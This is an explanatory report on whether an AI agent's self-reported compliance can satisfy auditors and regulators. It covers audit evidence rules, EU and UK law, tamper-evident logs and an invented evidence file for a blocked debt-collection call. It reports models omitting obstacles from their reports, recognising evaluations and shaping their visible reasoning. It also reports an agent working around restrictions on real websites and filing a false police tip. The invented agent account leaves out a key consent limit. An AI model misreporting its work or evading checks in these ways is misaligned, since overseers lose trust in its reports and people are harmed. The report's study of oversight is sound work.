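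| Payment that doesn't reward leniency | A central fund paid Gujarat's auditors a fixed fee. | Under the ordinary system, plants chose and paid their auditors, who hid most violations of the particulate limit. |

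## Whether an agent's own compliance record can satisfy an auditor or regulator

A firm that checks its own agent will eventually have to show the results to someone outside the firm. Its records may include the agent's own statement that it obeyed the law. Auditors already have rules for judging how reliable a company's records about itself are, and those rules apply fairly well to agents.

### What auditors accept as evidence

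The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for auditing companies listed in the United States. Many other countries use the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs). Both deal with financial statements, but their tests of evidence are general. The PCAOB's AS 1105 and ISA 500 require an auditor to obtain enough relevant and reliable evidence.

The relevance of audit evidence depends partly on how detailed it is, as the PCAOB emphasised when it amended AS 1105 in 2024. A dashboard showing that 99.8% of an agent's calls passed their compliance checks may be relevant to the agent's overall performance, but it doesn't help an auditor decide whether a particular call to a consumer was lawful.

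Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is usually more reliable than the company's own records, though those records are more reliable if the company has good controls over them. Evidence that auditors obtain directly is more reliable than evidence that reaches them through someone else. Auditors can also repeat a company's check themselves, which both standards call reperformance.

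Under AS 1105, an auditor can't conclude that a control works just by asking staff, and under ISA 580, written statements from management are necessary but not sufficient on their own. An agent's statement about itself deserves no more weight than a manager's, and arguably less, since a manager who signs a false statement can lose a job or face prosecution.

External evidence is less reliable once the company has handled it. Suppose a debt collector downloads its telephone carrier's call records and passes them to an auditor. For financial years starting on or after 15 December 2025, a new paragraph of AS 1105 covers such electronic information. The auditor must understand its source and how the company receives, maintains and processes it (PCAOB, 2025). The auditor must then test either the information or the controls over it, according to Deloitte's *PCAOB Releases Policy Statement on Evaluating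 Reliability of External Electronic Information* (2025). Auditors were unsure how to apply this. The Center for Audit Quality, a US body that represents audit firms, asked for written clarification in July 2025 (CAQ, 2025), and the PCAOB published a policy statement in September.

### Four records of the same call

Suppose a consumer complains about a call that the debt collector's agent made at 10 a.m. The collector could offer the auditor any of these records.

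| Record | What the auditor learns | Independence | Can an outsider repeat the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's statement: "This call complied with Regulation F" | The agent's conclusion | None, because the agent is judging itself | No |
| The agent's written reasoning | Which rules and facts the agent mentioned | None | Not reliably, because a second run may produce different reasoning |
| The log of a separate deterministic check | The rule, the inputs and the verdict | Separate from the agent, but the firm runs it | Yes, if the log contains every input |
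| A full trace with the rules in runnable form | Everything the check received, and what happened before and after | The firm still collected the data | Yes, with the firm's code or the outsider's own |

The deterministic log is much better evidence than either of the agent's accounts, because the agent can't influence it except through the facts it supplies. But an auditor who re-runs the check starts from the same stored facts. If a conversation with the consumer is missing from the firm's records, both the original check and the re-run will pass a call that broke the waiting rule. To find that error, the auditor needs a source outside the system, such as the carrier's records.

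A model-based check is harder to repeat. The same model can answer the same legal question differently on another day, and its developer may have withdrawn it by the time of the audit. The firm should therefore keep the exact prompt, the model version and the full answer. An auditor can then judge whether the model's stated reasons were sound, even if nobody can reproduce the answer.

### Why an agent's own account needs checking

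An agent can behave better and still leave more problems out of its reports. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI (November 2026) reported that its two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as missing files. An agent's compliance report could similarly fail to mention that the list of consumers who have asked for no more texts was missing. Extra instructions substantially reduced the omissions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Deployers may therefore be able to fix much of this problem, but they would have to test the fix on their own agent.

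Models are also getting better at recognising tests. According to the system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute (December 2026) found that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that suspects a test may not behave differently, but its suspicion makes it harder to infer ordinary behaviour from the results. Volkswagen exploited the same weakness in its emissions tests. Records of real work are therefore better evidence for an auditor.

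The institute's other findings weaken the case for relying on written reasoning. Frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. An auditor can still use the reasoning to find problems, since a line such as "I'll skip the consent check" is useful evidence of a violation. Reasoning that looks clean is much weaker evidence that the agent complied.

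An incident that Anthropic disclosed suggests that even a leading developer can take months to find a harmful act by its own agent. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The police marked it as spam and later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune (October 2026). Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The case isn't evidence that Claude lied about what it had done.

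### Who may assess a high-risk system in the EU

The EU's AI Act has the most explicit rules on when a company may assess itself. Before a high-risk AI system goes on sale or into use, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider is usually the company that develops the system and markets it under its own name. A company that builds and uses its own agent can be both provider and deployer.

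Some systems need a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out the assessment routes, and an amending regulation of July 2026 changed the route for regulated products.

| High-risk use | Who carries out the assessment |
|---|---|
| Employment, education, credit scoring, law enforcement and most other listed uses | The provider |
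| Biometrics | The provider or a notified body if the provider has fully applied official standards, otherwise a notified body |
| AI in products such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires |

A provider that assesses itself verifies its own quality management system and checks its technical documentation against the Act's requirements (Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*). Alternatively, a notified body examines both and then keeps the quality management system under surveillance (European Commission's *Annex VII*). In either case, a substantial change to the AI system requires a new assessment.

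EU law therefore lets providers assess their own systems before putting them on the market for most high-risk uses. The assessment covers the AI Act's own requirements, such as accuracy, logging and human oversight. It doesn't establish that every later action complies with consumer or privacy law. Debt collection by itself isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so a collector's agent may need no conformity assessment even if it regularly breaks the law. The Commission can require a notified body to assess systems for listed uses, but it must first consider how well self-assessment has prevented harm.

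After the assessment, the Act relies on logs and people. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically over their lifetime, and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months (European Commission's *Article 26*). The Act says what the logs are for but doesn't specify a format or required fields, according to Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*. Six months is short for disputes about individual acts, whereas Regulation F requires US debt collectors to keep records for three years after their last collection activity on a debt.

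IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, points out that an organisational chart doesn't prove that a deployer has met its duty to assign human oversight to competent people. It recommends recording the reviewer's name, what that person can decide, what triggers an intervention, the escalation route and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, largely because the technical standards were late. Some systems for public authorities have until August 2030, according to the law firm Cooley. The duty to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot has applied since 2 August 2026.

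The same regulation gives the EU's AI Office strong powers to check a company's own account of its compliance. The Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, along with systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff, order a company to keep data and appoint independent auditors. The Office can also fine a company for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A company could therefore commit a second violation if an agent's compliance report makes its record look better than it was and the company passes the report on without checking it.

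### Data protection and US supervisors

The GDPR already applies to agents that handle personal data. Under its accountability principle, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data must comply with the rules and be able to show that it does. A firm that otherwise complies but can't show how its agent used a customer's data may still breach that principle.

The UK has a similar law, and its data protection regulator, the ICO, addressed agents directly on 8 October 2026. Richard Nevinson, its director of technology regulation, said, "Autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The ICO had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments, in some of which agents had reportedly bypassed protections or used unauthorised channels. The ICO also opened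 a six-week call for evidence.

*AdTech 3.0* (November 2026), the ICO's report on online advertising, states that an organisation remains responsible for tasks it gives to an agent. The organisation needs evidence about its suppliers' data sources, purposes and controls, and labels or contractual assurances alone aren't enough. By the same reasoning, a vendor's "GDPR-compliant agent" badge would be weak evidence of a deployer's compliance. The report applies existing law and creates no new requirements for agents. The ICO is still developing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions.

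US financial supervisors have also relied on existing rules. FINRA told brokers in 2024 that its rules are technology-neutral and continue to apply when firms use generative AI. Its December 2025 oversight report listed risks from agents, including action without human approval and multi-step reasoning that is hard to trace, but created no new duties. Regulation F and the market access rule for brokers bind the firm whatever software it uses. None of these positions is a binding rule on when an agent's own compliance record is good enough.

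### A completed filing is not proof of compliance

Whether a firm's own record "satisfies" a regulator depends on what the regulator is using it for.

| Use of the record | Is the firm's own record enough? |
|---|---|
| Completing a procedure, such as the AI Act's internal assessment | Yes, where the law allows self-assessment |
| Answering an inspector's first questions | Often, but the inspector can ask for the underlying data |
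| Proving that a disputed act was lawful | Only if the facts and the reading of the law hold up |
| Avoiding liability | Not by itself |
| Reducing a penalty | Sometimes |

A regulator that accepts a filing has usually confirmed only that the firm filed it. Knight Capital's chief executive signed the annual certificate about five months before the router failed, which shows how much the first and third rows can differ.

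Documented checks matter most when liability depends partly on whether the firm took reasonable precautions. One example is the good-faith error defence in US debt collection, for which a log of working checks is useful evidence. However, the Supreme Court held in *Jerman v. Carlisle* (2010) that this defence doesn't cover mistakes about what the federal debt collection statute requires. A collector may therefore have a defence if a check allowed an unlawful call because the carrier's data was wrong, but not if the firm's lawyer misread the statute and a programmer coded that misreading accurately. In the second case, the log is mostly useful to the consumer as evidence against the collector.

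A new EU ban works in a similar way. Since 2 December 2026, providers may not market AI systems that make intimate images of real people without their consent. For a system with another purpose, the ban applies only if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Under the amending regulation's preamble, possible safeguards include runtime guardrails, and they should demonstrably prevent the images, or at least make them sufficiently unlikely. Whether the provider broke the law at all could therefore depend on test results and logs.

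In other cases the checks affect only the size of the penalty. Authorities setting a GDPR fine must consider the firm's technical and organisational measures, its efforts to limit the damage and its cooperation. In September 2024 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors assessing a company's compliance programme to ask whether the company monitors and tests its AI. The amended AI Act lets a company under investigation offer commitments, which the AI Office can make binding before closing the case. The office can reopen the case if the company breaks them or supplied misleading information. Reliable logs help a company make such commitments and show that it kept them.

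The same logs can count against a firm. A debt collector that recorded 300 warnings about early-morning calls and did nothing has documented its own negligence. Firms therefore have good reason to assign someone to read the logs. If a firm kept fewer records instead, it would also lose its defence.

### The case for self-checking, and ways to make it credible

Outsiders can't examine everything an agent does, and a small sample will usually miss rare violations. A runtime check examines every call and can stop one before it is dialed, whereas an audit may find the problem a year later. Software also records the same fields for each call, while human collectors write notes in their own words or not at all, so odd patterns are easier to find in the software's records. For these reasons, outside verification works best as a test of the firm's own checks, not as a replacement for them.

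The most direct test of a firm's compliance records is for a third party to replay them. To support this, Kahani and colleagues also wrote their data protection rules in a policy file that an auditor can run on a stored trace with standard software. The two versions gave the same verdicts on every trace, which is good evidence that the monitor enforces the written policy. But both versions depend on the same labels, so an auditor should relabel some of the original messages before replaying the traces.

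Replay is of little use if the firm can rewrite the record first. Ordinary application logs capture what an agent did, but as Help Net Security notes, the trouble starts when a regulator asks for proof, months later, that nobody changed them. One remedy is a chain of hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from data. The fingerprint of each entry also depends on the one before:

*h*ᵢ = hash(entryᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

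Changing an old entry changes every fingerprint after it. The firm could still hide a change by recomputing the whole chain, so it should send the latest fingerprint to an outside party every day. The chain can't reveal an action that was never logged, but the auditor can check for missing calls by comparing the number in the log with the number the carrier billed, much as Knight could have compared the orders entering its router with those leaving it.

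People can also review a random sample of the actions that passed. If they check *n* actions and find no violation, they can be 95% confident that the true violation rate is below about 3/*n*. A clean sample of 300 is therefore still consistent with a rate of almost 1%, or nearly 1,000 unlawful actions in 100,000. To lower that limit to 0.1%, reviewers would have to check about 3,000 actions, which takes 150 hours at three minutes each. Firms can reduce the work by sampling risky actions more heavily, provided they take some from every group.

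Incident reporting covers what sampling misses. Under the AI Act, a deployer that identifies a serious incident with a high-risk system must immediately inform the provider, and then the authorities. This works only if deployers look for incidents, because a firm that never reads its logs will identify very few. Regulators could also ask how long each incident went undetected, which would have been informative in the Philadelphia case.

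In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Clark suggest that governments license private regulators, require firms to buy oversight from one of them, and hold those regulators to publicly chosen outcomes. Private regulators could hire specialists and update their methods faster than most agencies. The danger is that firms will choose the most lenient regulator.

The EU's notified bodies are the nearest existing equivalent, and the AI Act deals with this danger only in part. A provider can normally choose any notified body. For high-risk systems under the AI Office that need an outside assessment, the Commission assigns the work to a notified body acting on its behalf and can withdraw the task if the body performs poorly. The provider still pays the body directly. A licensing scheme for AI agents would do better to copy Gujarat's reformed pollution audits, in which auditors were randomly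 assigned, paid from a central fund and routinely rechecked.

### An evidence file for one blocked call

Most of these ideas can fit in the file for a single action. In Kahani and colleagues' system, the audit trace keeps every event, including blocked ones. Each verdict identifies the rule, the event, the type of data and the decision, but a legal dispute requires more than the trace and verdicts provide.

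The following file is invented. It uses the call that the program blocked on Monday 15 June 2026 in the earlier Regulation F example. The consumer had spoken to the agent on Tuesday 9 June and asked for a call on Friday.

| Item | Entry | How an outsider can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | At 10:00:03 a.m. Chicago time, the agent asked to dial the consumer's mobile about debt 4471. | Look for the request in the log of the software that controls the telephone system. |
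| Rule | § 1006.14(b)(2)(i)(B), as in force on 15 June 2026. The firm counts the day of a conversation as the first of seven. | Compare the official text for that date with the lawyer's signed note. |
| Code | Version 3.2 of the call check, with its fingerprint | Run the stored version on the dated examples in the CFPB commentary. |
| Facts | A conversation about the debt on 9 June, and consent to a call on 12 June only | Listen to the recording of 9 June. |
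| State of the data | The call history and consent ledger had both loaded by 10:00:02. | Check the databases' own logs. |
| Verdict | "Presumed violation: too soon." The software blocked the call. | Run the check again on the stored facts. |
| What followed | No contact by any channel that day. A call on 16 June passed the check. | Compare the carrier's records and the email and text logs. |
| Human review | A compliance officer drew the case at random on 22 June, reached a decision before seeing the verdict, and agreed with it. | Ask the officer to explain the decision. |
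| Agent's account (unverified) | "The consumer agreed to further calls." | Compare it with the recording. |
| Integrity | The fingerprint of this entry and the one before it, with a receipt from an outside timestamp service | Recompute the chain and compare it with the receipt. |

The agent's account is close to the truth but leaves out that the consent covered only Friday. If the check had relied on that account, it might have let the call through. The entry is still worth keeping, because the firm would know from a pattern of such omissions that something is wrong with the agent.

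An auditor should first work out the facts from the call recording and the carrier's data, then run the check. If the auditor's facts differ from those in the file, the firm has a data problem that probably affects other calls. If the facts match but the auditor's own program gives a different verdict, either someone made a coding error or the two sides read the rule differently. A lawyer should decide which reading is right, and the firm should recheck past calls under the corrected rule.

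The file contains personal data, so the firm should restrict access to it and delete it when the retention period ends. The firm can store a reference to the recording instead of a copy, as long as it keeps the recording until it deletes the file.

The firm shouldn't choose which files the auditor sees, because a folder of blocked calls would leave out any violations the check missed. The auditor should draw calls at random from the carrier's records and ask for the same file on each one. A call with no file would be the most important finding, because it would mean that the agent or someone at the firm can place calls without going through the check.
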